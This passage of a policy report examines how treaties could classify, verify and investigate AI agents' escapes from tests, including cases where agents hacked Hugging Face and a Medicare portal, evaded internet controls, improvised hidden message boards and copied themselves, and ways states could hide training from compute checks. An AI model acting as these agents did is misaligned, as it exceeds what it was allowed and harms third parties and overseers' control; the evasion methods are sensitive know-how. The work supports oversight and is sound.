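| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organisations |
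|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Medium: private code, data and credentials taken | Low: non-public data read, no sign of access to patients' records | Medium: malicious code ran on 15 systems |
| Scale | High: about 700 agents | Low: one agent and one portal | Medium: three models and three organisations |
| Foreseeability | High: warnings from May onwards | Medium: agents had already evaded internet controls in May | Medium: errors in setting up the tests |
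| Concealment or delay | Low: victim told the day OpenAI made the connection | High: 29 days between internal record and email | Medium: tests from April, disclosure at the end of July |
| Border crossed | Low: both companies are American | High: an American company's agent in a foreign government's system | Unclear |

If low counts as zero, medium as one and high as two, the Hugging Face and Medicare cases both score five, for nearly opposite reasons. Hugging Face was a large attack that OpenAI disclosed quickly, while Medicare was a small one that it disclosed late. The total does not show this difference, and it also depends on what counts as one case. If inspectors treated the intrusions that OpenAI reported to more than 100 organisations as a single failure of control, the scale of the Medicare case would rise to high and its total to seven.

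The border criterion gives the oddest results. If a treaty covered only incidents that crossed a border, it would include a single agent reading statistics in Canberra's systems but leave out 700 agents attacking a company in the developer's own country. The larger attack is better evidence that the developer had lost control of its agents, and the next one could hit a target in any country. It makes more sense to use border crossings to decide which governments must be told, and to judge seriousness by the other criteria.

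Foreseeability should be judged by what a developer with adequate monitoring would have known. If it were judged by what the developer actually knew, a company that kept no logs could claim to have been taken by surprise, while OpenAI could not, because its monitoring produced alerts and its report described them. Harm also depends partly on luck. The agent in the Medicare portal might have found patients' records on the same server, which would have made the harm greater without OpenAI having been any more careless.

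A treaty could drop the total and treat a breach as serious if either its results were grave or the developer behaved badly, by ignoring clear warnings or withholding what it knew. The Hugging Face case would probably qualify because of the ignored warnings, and the Medicare case because of the delay. Anthropic's cases would stay open until someone established when the company first knew. A serious breach is supposed to justify an outside investigation, but it may take an investigation to find out whether the breach was serious. The treaty would therefore need a lower bar for preliminary fact-finding than for declaring a serious breach.

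### Is a misconfigured test a breach by the developer?

All three cases happened while companies were training or testing their own models, and no one at the companies told the agents to attack these organisations. Perhaps the most contested question the cases raise is whether that excuses the developer.

There are good reasons to hold the developer responsible. It chooses the model, the task, the network connections and the safeguards to switch off, while the organisation that gets hacked has no say in these choices. If a configuration error were a complete defence, every developer would plead one, and outsiders would struggle to tell a careless test from a deliberate attack. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, made a similar point, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", Information Age reports.

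The argument against counting every escape as a serious breach is that an international limit on dangerous abilities depends on developers testing for them, and realistic hacking tests will sometimes go wrong. A developer that expected every escape to count as a breach might run easier tests, keep fewer records or stop inviting outside investigators. The agents at Hugging Face exploited previously unknown flaws, and ExploitGym accidentally included impossible tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated.

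The Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which lies between these positions. It would apply where a company's model does harm and the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it, so an escape alone would not be enough. In the Hugging Face case, the argument would be about OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after it discovered that agents had taken over part of its research systems. OpenAI had blocked the known routes, but some of its responders had known since late June that agents were using the shared software store as a message board, so a court might reasonably find that it restarted too soon. Anthropic's liability would depend on what checks it ran before telling its models that they had no internet access.

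This middle position seems the most workable. It treats a first escape from a carefully prepared test as an accident to report, and a repeat after clear warnings as a breach. Failing to report would be a separate violation, and much easier to prove than carelessness, because it depends on dates rather than on what counts as reasonable care.

The rule would also have to cover tests run by someone other than the developer. Wijk and colleagues point to an incident report by Britain's AISI on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests, and note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. When an agent escapes from such a test, the developer trained the model but the tester set up the network. A treaty that placed duties only on developers would not bind the tester, even if the tester were part of a government that had signed it.

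## Detecting violations that are kept hidden

The Medicare breach became known because OpenAI reported it. A government that deliberately exceeds an international limit will not report itself, and it may order companies on its territory to keep quiet too. Other governments then have to find out about the violation from the chips, the buildings or the people involved.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, assume that each state first declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it runs on them. Whoever checks these declarations has four questions to answer:

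1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Are the declared clusters also doing undeclared work?
4. Are there clusters that nobody has declared?

A violator has to get past only one of these questions and will pick the one where detection is least likely. The system is therefore about as effective as its weakest part. For example, perfect cameras in every declared data centre would not detect a secret one.

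Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. One layer is part of the chip, two use devices attached to it, and three rely on people. The proposals cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss many of the same methods and estimate how long each would take to prepare. They assume an opponent who has a government's resources and is willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

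### Checks inside the chip

A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software is on an approved list. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording the model, code and data it used. A second feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a developer's model without seeing it, and without the developer seeing the test. This layer gives the most complete view of what a chip does, but if it works, it reveals only whether the job was legal.

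Detection that relies on features built into chips would miss any chip that lacked them. Designers could go further and make chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence, so that a hidden cluster would soon be useless. But whoever issued the licences could then shut down another country's AI industry.

The main difficulty is that the owner of a chip can spend as long as they like attacking it. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protective technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

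Proving where a chip is would be easier than proving what it does. Servers around the world could send the chip a signal and work out its rough location from how quickly it replied. This would fail if someone extracted the chip's private key, the secret number that proves its identity, because another machine could then answer in its place.

### Devices attached to the chip

Network taps, the second layer, record a random sample of the data passing between chips. If the traffic does not match the declared job, the cluster was doing something else. Taps between racks of servers would be fairly easy to add but would miss much of the traffic. Tapping every link would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Taps also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the owner hands over the keys, which weakens the owner's security. The proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee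 (FlexHEG) would put a secure processor beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

The third layer consists of sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would compare the readings with those expected from the declared work. They would also rerun random pieces of that work in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, too little is left for a large forbidden job.

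These sums are imprecise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP actually takes 1.5 × 10^25. An owner could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the spare computing power for a secret job. Even a 1% error in a data centre with 100,000 chips would hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

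An owner could also disguise training as the ordinary running of a finished model. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a model uses 20%. The owner could remove the difference by slowing the training to 20%. Training would then take twice as long, which a determined government would accept. Inspectors could make this harder by recording the power use of each permitted job while reading its code, then investigating any later departure from the pattern. Those inspectors would see some of a country's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart suggest they might have to live on site with restricted contact with home.

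They consider a much simpler check among the most promising in the short term, and the draft treaty also allows for it. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for running a finished model but not for training one across groups. Inspectors could confirm this setup with cameras and visits, without reading any code. The restriction would hinder some legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

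### Inspectors, employees and spies

Inspectors at a declared data centre would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, install cameras and watch the exits to stop anyone removing chips unseen. They could also compare the building with its plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Inspection can often replace technology that is not ready. For example, if inspectors are allowed to read all the code, no special chip is needed to report on it. But greater access also makes it easier to steal secrets, and routine visits do not uncover undeclared sites.

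The three remaining layers rely on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and report anything false. Rewards and offers of asylum would encourage them to come forward. Interviews could also expose people who did not intend to reveal anything, if their accounts were inconsistent. Intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other state's cooperation.

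People can reveal any kind of violation, including attempts to tamper with the chips and sensors. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a project of that kind would normally have hundreds of possible witnesses. A secret project could use a small, loyal team under surveillance, especially if AI systems did more of the research. Developers could train those systems to report violations, but a government that wanted to cheat could retrain them not to.

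Evidence from spies is also hard to show to other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States. This arrangement would fail if both were cheating and preferred to keep quiet about it.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates of how feasible the main methods were and how long they would take to develop:

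| Method | Feasibility and lead time | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | High, under 1 year | Locations and layouts of sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Few, since nobody reads code |
| Comparing chip activity with a recorded pattern | High, under 2 years | Code, during temporary access |
| Locating chips by signal delay | High, 2 to 4 years | A chip's approximate location |
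| Repeating declared work | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Models, data and code, if the trusted site leaks |
| FlexHEG devices | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Models and code, if the device has a hidden flaw |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High, under 1 year | Anything staff know, unless questions are narrow |
| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | The outside of buildings |

The methods that could be ready soonest are mostly the least technical. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the specific research problems they listed were receiving little or no work, so progress on the other methods has probably been slow.

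### Three tasks, one of them much harder

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means following new chips from the factory to a monitored site.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding the chips that already exist outside the monitored sites.
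- Preventing escape from control means making sure that nobody uses monitored chips for a violation.

They reviewed eight proposals, including the papers by Baker and by Scher and their colleagues, and found that these concentrate on the third task.

Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already manage the first and third tasks, because each has a reliable last resort. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so states could halt production. At a monitored site, inspectors could cut the power. Both measures would be very expensive, and the paper leaves aside legal and commercial obstacles. Hidden capacity has no comparable last resort, because inspectors can't cut the power to a cluster they haven't found.

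The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building:

| Size in H100s | Power use | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None, because it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

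A computer program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study based on public data, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it did not test sites that someone was trying to hide. A government could try to hide a site by generating its own electricity or building underground, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

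Sales and company records help narrow the search. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use, but the figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings, partly because a developer could split a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000.

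### The enforcement breaking point

A policy's enforcement breaking point is the threshold, in FLOP or a similar measure, at which the policy stops being effective. If a treaty sets its limit below that point, the policy cannot enforce the limit.

Satellite searches become unreliable below about 10,000 chips. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is roughly the lowest limit on a three-month run that satellites alone could enforce. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 30 times lower, so a much smaller and less conspicuous site could reach it. Two other proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach that limit, so satellites would be much more useful for enforcing it, at least against a run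 at a single site.

But a limit that is enforceable today may not stay useful as training methods improve. If compute needs fall threefold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, which Scher and Thiergart also use, a dangerous ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty leaves unregistered, would finish that run in about 67 days. If compute needs fell sixfold a year, the run would take about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, and the same chips would finish it in just over eight days.

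| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling threefold | Time on 16 chips | FLOP needed, falling sixfold | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 603 days | 1.7 × 10^23 | 301 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 201 days | 2.8 × 10^22 | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1.4 days |

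Sixteen chips use about as much electricity as 18 American homes, so neither satellites nor power companies would detect them. After about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, the run would also need less than 10^22 FLOP, and the draft treaty requires no approval for runs that small. Acquiring the ability would then be legal unless states lowered the limit.

The higher limit of 10^27 FLOP would only delay the problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 3 × 10^25, the level at which satellite detection fails, in a little over three years. If it falls sixfold a year, that would happen in about two.

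These rates are very uncertain. The threefold figure is an estimate of past progress, and the sixfold figure doubles it to show how much the answer depends on the rate. If the requirement only halved each year, 16 chips would still take 226 days after three years. The estimate is for AI performance in general and may not hold for a particular ability, such as breaking into computers. Automated AI research could make the requirement fall faster, while the draft treaty's ban on some research is meant to slow the fall. A small cluster may also lack the necessary memory.

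### Why conduct is harder to verify than training

Most of these checks are designed to detect training, which keeps many chips working together for weeks. A ban on agents copying themselves or breaking into computers, however, concerns what finished models do. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model and confirm that each had the required supervision.

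An agent might use the same chips for permitted work, such as repairing a customer's software, and forbidden work, such as attacking a foreign ministry's network. Scher and Thiergart expect that, from outside the chip, a model answering questions about sport would look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. Dividing chips into groups with slow connections between them would not help, because that method is designed to let finished models keep running.

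Inspectors could tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones by reading what goes into and comes out of the model, but this would expose customers' private data and possibly state secrets. They could limit the exposure by having a trusted data centre check a random sample of the records. If the centre checked one job in a thousand, it would have a 0.1% chance of catching a single forbidden job, and an operator would have to run about 690 of them before the chance of detection reached 50%. Sampling could therefore expose a long hacking campaign but would almost certainly miss an agent that copied itself once.

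A small copy can also run almost anywhere. The best way to track copies is to keep the weights inside a few well-guarded data centres, but protecting them against the most capable states could take many years. It is also too late to do this for models whose weights are already public, such as the self-copying Qwen models. Anthropic's researchers got models running on devices as cheap as television boxes, which no chip register would cover. Baker and colleagues exclude such small-scale use from most of their claims, and acknowledge that an advanced model might be dangerous even at a small scale.

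Evidence of an intrusion is most likely to come from the victim. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An idle copy of an AI on a rented server has no victim to report it, and neither does automated research inside a company. Other states would probably learn of those only from an employee or a spy.

### Does verification have to come first?

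Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their AI if they cannot check that their rivals are doing the same, since a state that complied alone would still face most of the danger. On this view, governments should fund verification research now, so that they have tested methods when a crisis makes them willing to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention supports their case, because it had no system for verifying compliance and failed to restrain the Soviet Union.

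Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of work, but think states could probably verify many agreements at short notice if inspectors had enough access. Ideally, the checks would make a forbidden run at least 100 times slower. Weaker checks can still be useful in combination. Three independent checks, each with a 40% chance of catching a violation, would together have a 78% chance.

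In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a small, loyal team at an isolated site could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and most informants at once. Checks that guard against different ways of cheating also do not reinforce each other. Better monitoring of declared chips, for example, does not make a hidden cluster easier to find.

Partial checks may be enough if a state could gain little from a violation small enough to stay hidden. Chip tracking, satellites and informants would together have a fair chance of exposing a project that needed 100,000 chips to gain an advantage, but even very good checks would probably miss one that needed only 16. Waiting for better checks might not help, because in the meantime the compute needed would keep falling and more untracked chips would leave the factories. That is a strong reason to start registering chips and protecting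 whistleblowers before any limit exists.

Verification also matters less where cheating brings little benefit. Almost no government would gain from an agent that copies itself without permission, so states could reasonably accept a ban on that with weak checks. Verification matters more for a low cap on training, because states would have to give up something valuable and trust that their rivals had done the same. The hardest case is a ban on using agents to break into foreign computers, because governments have strong reasons to do this in secret and none of the six layers would reliably catch them.

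## Who could investigate, and with what powers

No international body has the power to investigate an AI developer. Some national and regional authorities do, and several began to use it in the second half of 2026. The treaties on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons and the rules for investigating air accidents offer models for an international inquiry, although some of these models have rarely or never worked.

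### What authorities can already demand

The European Commission has the most detailed powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has been able to enforce the Act against their developers since 2 August 2026. It usually starts with a request for information, and a developer that sends wrong, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first requests went out in late August.

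If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states, but the board cannot veto the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand a model's weights, its source code, the machines it runs on, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off logging of their work so that it cannot learn what they are looking for. In urgent cases the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the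 five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

METR and Redwood's investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could demand that access if the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened at Hugging Face. Even on this reading, the Commission could not examine a dangerous internal model until it had escaped.

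The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

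These powers apply to American companies because those companies want to sell in Europe. But the Commission cannot use them to search an office or seize a server in San Francisco, and a foreign military laboratory that sells nothing in Europe could ignore the Commission.

On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An unnamed source told Curi that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify. The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, but its authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it could more easily establish that a company misled customers about safety than why an agent attacked a foreign government. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share evidence with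 foreign agencies investigating similar conduct, but does not require it to.

Congress can investigate almost anything on which it could legislate. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). A letter, unlike a subpoena, is only a request. When House members asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August, they received some a week late, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026). Committees can issue subpoenas, and control of that power passes to the Democrats in both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). However, a subpoena could not compel a foreign engineer living abroad to testify.

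The Trump administration also told AI companies in October that they must report and fix security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The announcement named no penalty for companies that don't report incidents, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Its effect remains to be seen, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Unlike the FTC or a Senate committee, prosecutors can get search warrants, but they generally need a foreign government's help to get evidence abroad.

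Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A scheduled audit is unlikely to coincide with an incident, so it would probably help investigators most by giving companies a reason to keep good records.

All these authorities investigate companies. If a company's own government ordered a violation or wanted to conceal it, foreign investigators would need that government's consent, and a treaty is the usual way to get consent in advance.

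### Chemical weapons: inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the strongest right of inspection in any of these treaties. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the accused has declared the site, and the accused has no right to refuse. Inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

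The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. If it gets only the minimum notice, up to five days can pass between that notice and entry. To make it harder to remove evidence, the state must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors can then watch the exits. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours.

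The host can protect secrets through managed access, which means negotiating what inspectors see. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The threat of inspection may deter violations. Governments may also fear that a request would reveal their intelligence, prompt a demand in return, or lead to an inspection that finds nothing and appears to clear the accused. With no known cases to study, researchers cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

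### Nuclear material: North Korea in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seek a special inspection when a state's declarations and the agency's routine visits do not give it enough information. It can do this without an accusation from another state, but the inspected state must agree to give access. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can call on it to comply and then report it to the UN Security Council.

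North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that might hold the waste. On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, claiming they were military sites, and 31 days after the request it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which in May called on the country to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but inspectors still did not get into the sites.

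The case is mixed evidence for inspections. The agency caught North Korea's false declaration because plutonium leaves chemical traces that the country could not explain away. Its refusal to allow access then turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding. But without access, nobody could establish how much plutonium was missing. The agency's only earlier special inspection, in Romania in 1992, took place at the government's request.

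### Chemical attacks in Syria

Since the 1980s the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member can make such a report, and the Secretary-General can act on it without a Security Council vote, using a roster of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The experts need the host country's permission to enter.

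Syria asked the UN to investigate in March 2013, after an attack at Khan al-Assal. Other governments wanted the UN team to examine further incidents, and the argument over access lasted until August. Three days after the team reached Damascus, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit the suburb of Ghouta. The investigators reached Ghouta five days after the attack, where they interviewed survivors and took samples. Within a month, they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. They did not identify the attacker because their mandate was only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used.

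Three more bodies followed as governments argued about that omission. An OPCW fact-finding mission, created in 2014, also established only whether attacks had happened. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify those responsible, which blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in 2017. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself. The OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, although Syria had refused to let the team in.

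Investigators were therefore able to name those responsible without access to the country, using samples, witnesses and satellite images. But it took three years from the 2017 attacks, and members had to find a forum in which nobody had a veto.

### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a different voting rule, under which at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an on-site inspection within 96 hours of the request. A member state can base its request on data from a worldwide network of sensors or from its own satellites and instruments. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days, with managed access at sensitive sites. They have only held exercises so far because the treaty is not in force. Several states whose ratification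 it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

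In an earlier accident, evidence survived without any inspection. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes. When outside scientists were allowed to visit in 1992, this material helped them trace the outbreak to the laboratory. The Soviet Union could hide the cause for 13 years partly because no foreign government could demand to see the records.

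### Air accidents: causes instead of blame

Under rules attached to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the state where an airliner crashes must investigate. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and suggest questions for witnesses. The only purpose of the inquiry is to prevent further accidents. Authorities should keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings unless the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. A preliminary report is due in 30 days, and the final one within a year if possible.

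This arrangement works in hundreds of cases because everyone involved wants to know what went wrong. It is less complete when someone may have caused the crash on purpose. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the safety inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile but not who fired it. Prosecutors from five countries ran a separate criminal inquiry, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men who did not attend the trial.

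### The choices a treaty would have to make

| Model | Who can start an inquiry | Who can block it | Does it name the guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | Any member | 31 of 41 Council members | Inspectors report facts and the Council judges |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | In practice, the inspected state | The Board can find a state in breach |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | The Secretary-General, after a member's report | The host, by refusing entry | No |
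| UN and OPCW joint mechanism, Syria | The Security Council | Any permanent member | Yes |
| Nuclear test inspection | Any member | 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting for it | Inspectors gather facts that may identify the violator |
| Biological weapons complaint | Any member, through the Security Council | Any permanent member | The treaty leaves this open |
| Air accident inquiry | The state where it happened | No one has a formal veto | No |

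How a voting rule treats neutral members may matter more than the size of the majority it requires. Suppose a 51-member council is considering an accuser's request for an inspection. Twenty members support the accuser, 12 support the accused, and 19 stay neutral to avoid offending either. The inspection fails under the nuclear test rule, which requires 30 votes to approve it, but goes ahead under the chemical weapons rule, which requires 39 votes to block it. The draft superintelligence treaty is stricter than either because it requires unanimity.

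A right to inspect on demand invites abuse, for instance by a state that wants to look inside a rival's most valuable company. The chemical weapons treaty discourages this by letting the Council examine whether a request was abusive and charge the accuser for the inspection. The Council could also reject a baseless request, though getting 31 votes within 12 hours would be difficult.

Managed access protects trade secrets by restricting what investigators see, the aviation rules by restricting what others can do with the evidence, and the EU's regulation by restricting who sees it. When a company accused under the AI Act wants to read documents containing another firm's secrets, the Commission normally shows them only to named outside lawyers and experts, who must report any job they take with the company or a competitor in the next three years. The Commission must also consider whether its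 own experts have had a contract with any AI developer in the past 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but experts without such contracts may be hard to find, because developers employ or hire many of the people with the relevant expertise.

### An invented case

Suppose a hosting company in state A finds 40 rented machines running copies of a model it does not recognise, and something on those machines is trying to rent more. The first copy arrived from a frontier developer's data centre in state B. State A accuses the developer of letting a self-copying agent loose. The developer replies that someone must have stolen its weights. Both states are parties to a treaty that bans unauthorised self-replication and allows challenge inspections.

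Investigators would need the evidence below. The times are rough estimates, since much depends on how each company has configured its systems.

| Evidence | What it could establish | How soon it could be lost | What managed access could permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the running copies, in A | What the agent was doing and on whose instructions | As soon as someone switches the machines off | A can copy it without B's consent |
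| Network logs, in both states | When the first copy left, and by what route | Days or weeks, as new entries replace old ones | Entries for the suspected addresses and dates only |
| Logs of the agent's actions, in B | Whether the agent, an employee or an intruder started the copying | Minutes, if anyone with administrator rights deletes them | Searches in a sealed room, with customers' data masked |
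| Weights, in B | Whether the copies came from this model | Minutes to delete, though A holds a copy | A comparison on a sealed machine that reports only the degree of similarity |
| Training and test records, in B | Whether the developer had seen this behaviour before | Weeks or months, as staff clear old files | Results and warnings about copying, without training methods |
| Staff interviews, in B | Who knew, and what they did about it | A day, if staff agree on a story; otherwise memories fade over weeks | Private interviews limited to the incident |

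State A immediately faces a conflict between stopping the copies from spreading and preserving evidence. Switching the machines off would stop the spread but erase their memory, which may include the agent's latest instructions. The hosting company could instead disconnect the machines from the network, leave them running and copy their memory before shutting them down, if its staff know how and act quickly.

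The weights are the easiest evidence to compare without exposing them. A program can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, from any file. If the files in A and B produce the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. A different hash would not clear the developer, because changing even one weight changes the hash completely, and an agent might compress the model to fit on cheaper machines. Inspectors would then need the sealed machine, which could compare the weights directly or run both models on the same thousands of questions.

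A match would show where the copies came from but not who made them, and even less if the developer had published the weights. Only logs and interviews could show whether the model escaped or was stolen, and the developer controls both.

The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would be too slow, because in five days an employee, or an agent that still had administrator rights, could delete every log. The treaty would therefore need a separate evidence-preservation order that took effect within about an hour of the accusation, before anyone voted on an inspection. The developer could send encrypted copies of its logs to a neutral third state, which would store them but could not read them, so no secrets would be revealed if the inspection never went ahead.

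An inspection would still fail if the logs had already expired. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived 83 days after the intrusion. If the portal's operator had kept logs for 30 days, it would have lost its records of the intrusion 53 days before the email; with 90 days, it would have had a week left to save them. A rule on how long operators must keep logs would help investigators more than a faster inspection team.

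The rules on managed access would also need rewriting. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect business data while inspectors test the pipes and tanks, but doing the same at an AI developer would hide nearly everything relevant. The EU's approach suits software better because it starts from the access that employees have. However, its power to switch off logging would let the developer claim later that the inspectors had planted or altered evidence. It would be better for a neutral party to log what the inspectors do.

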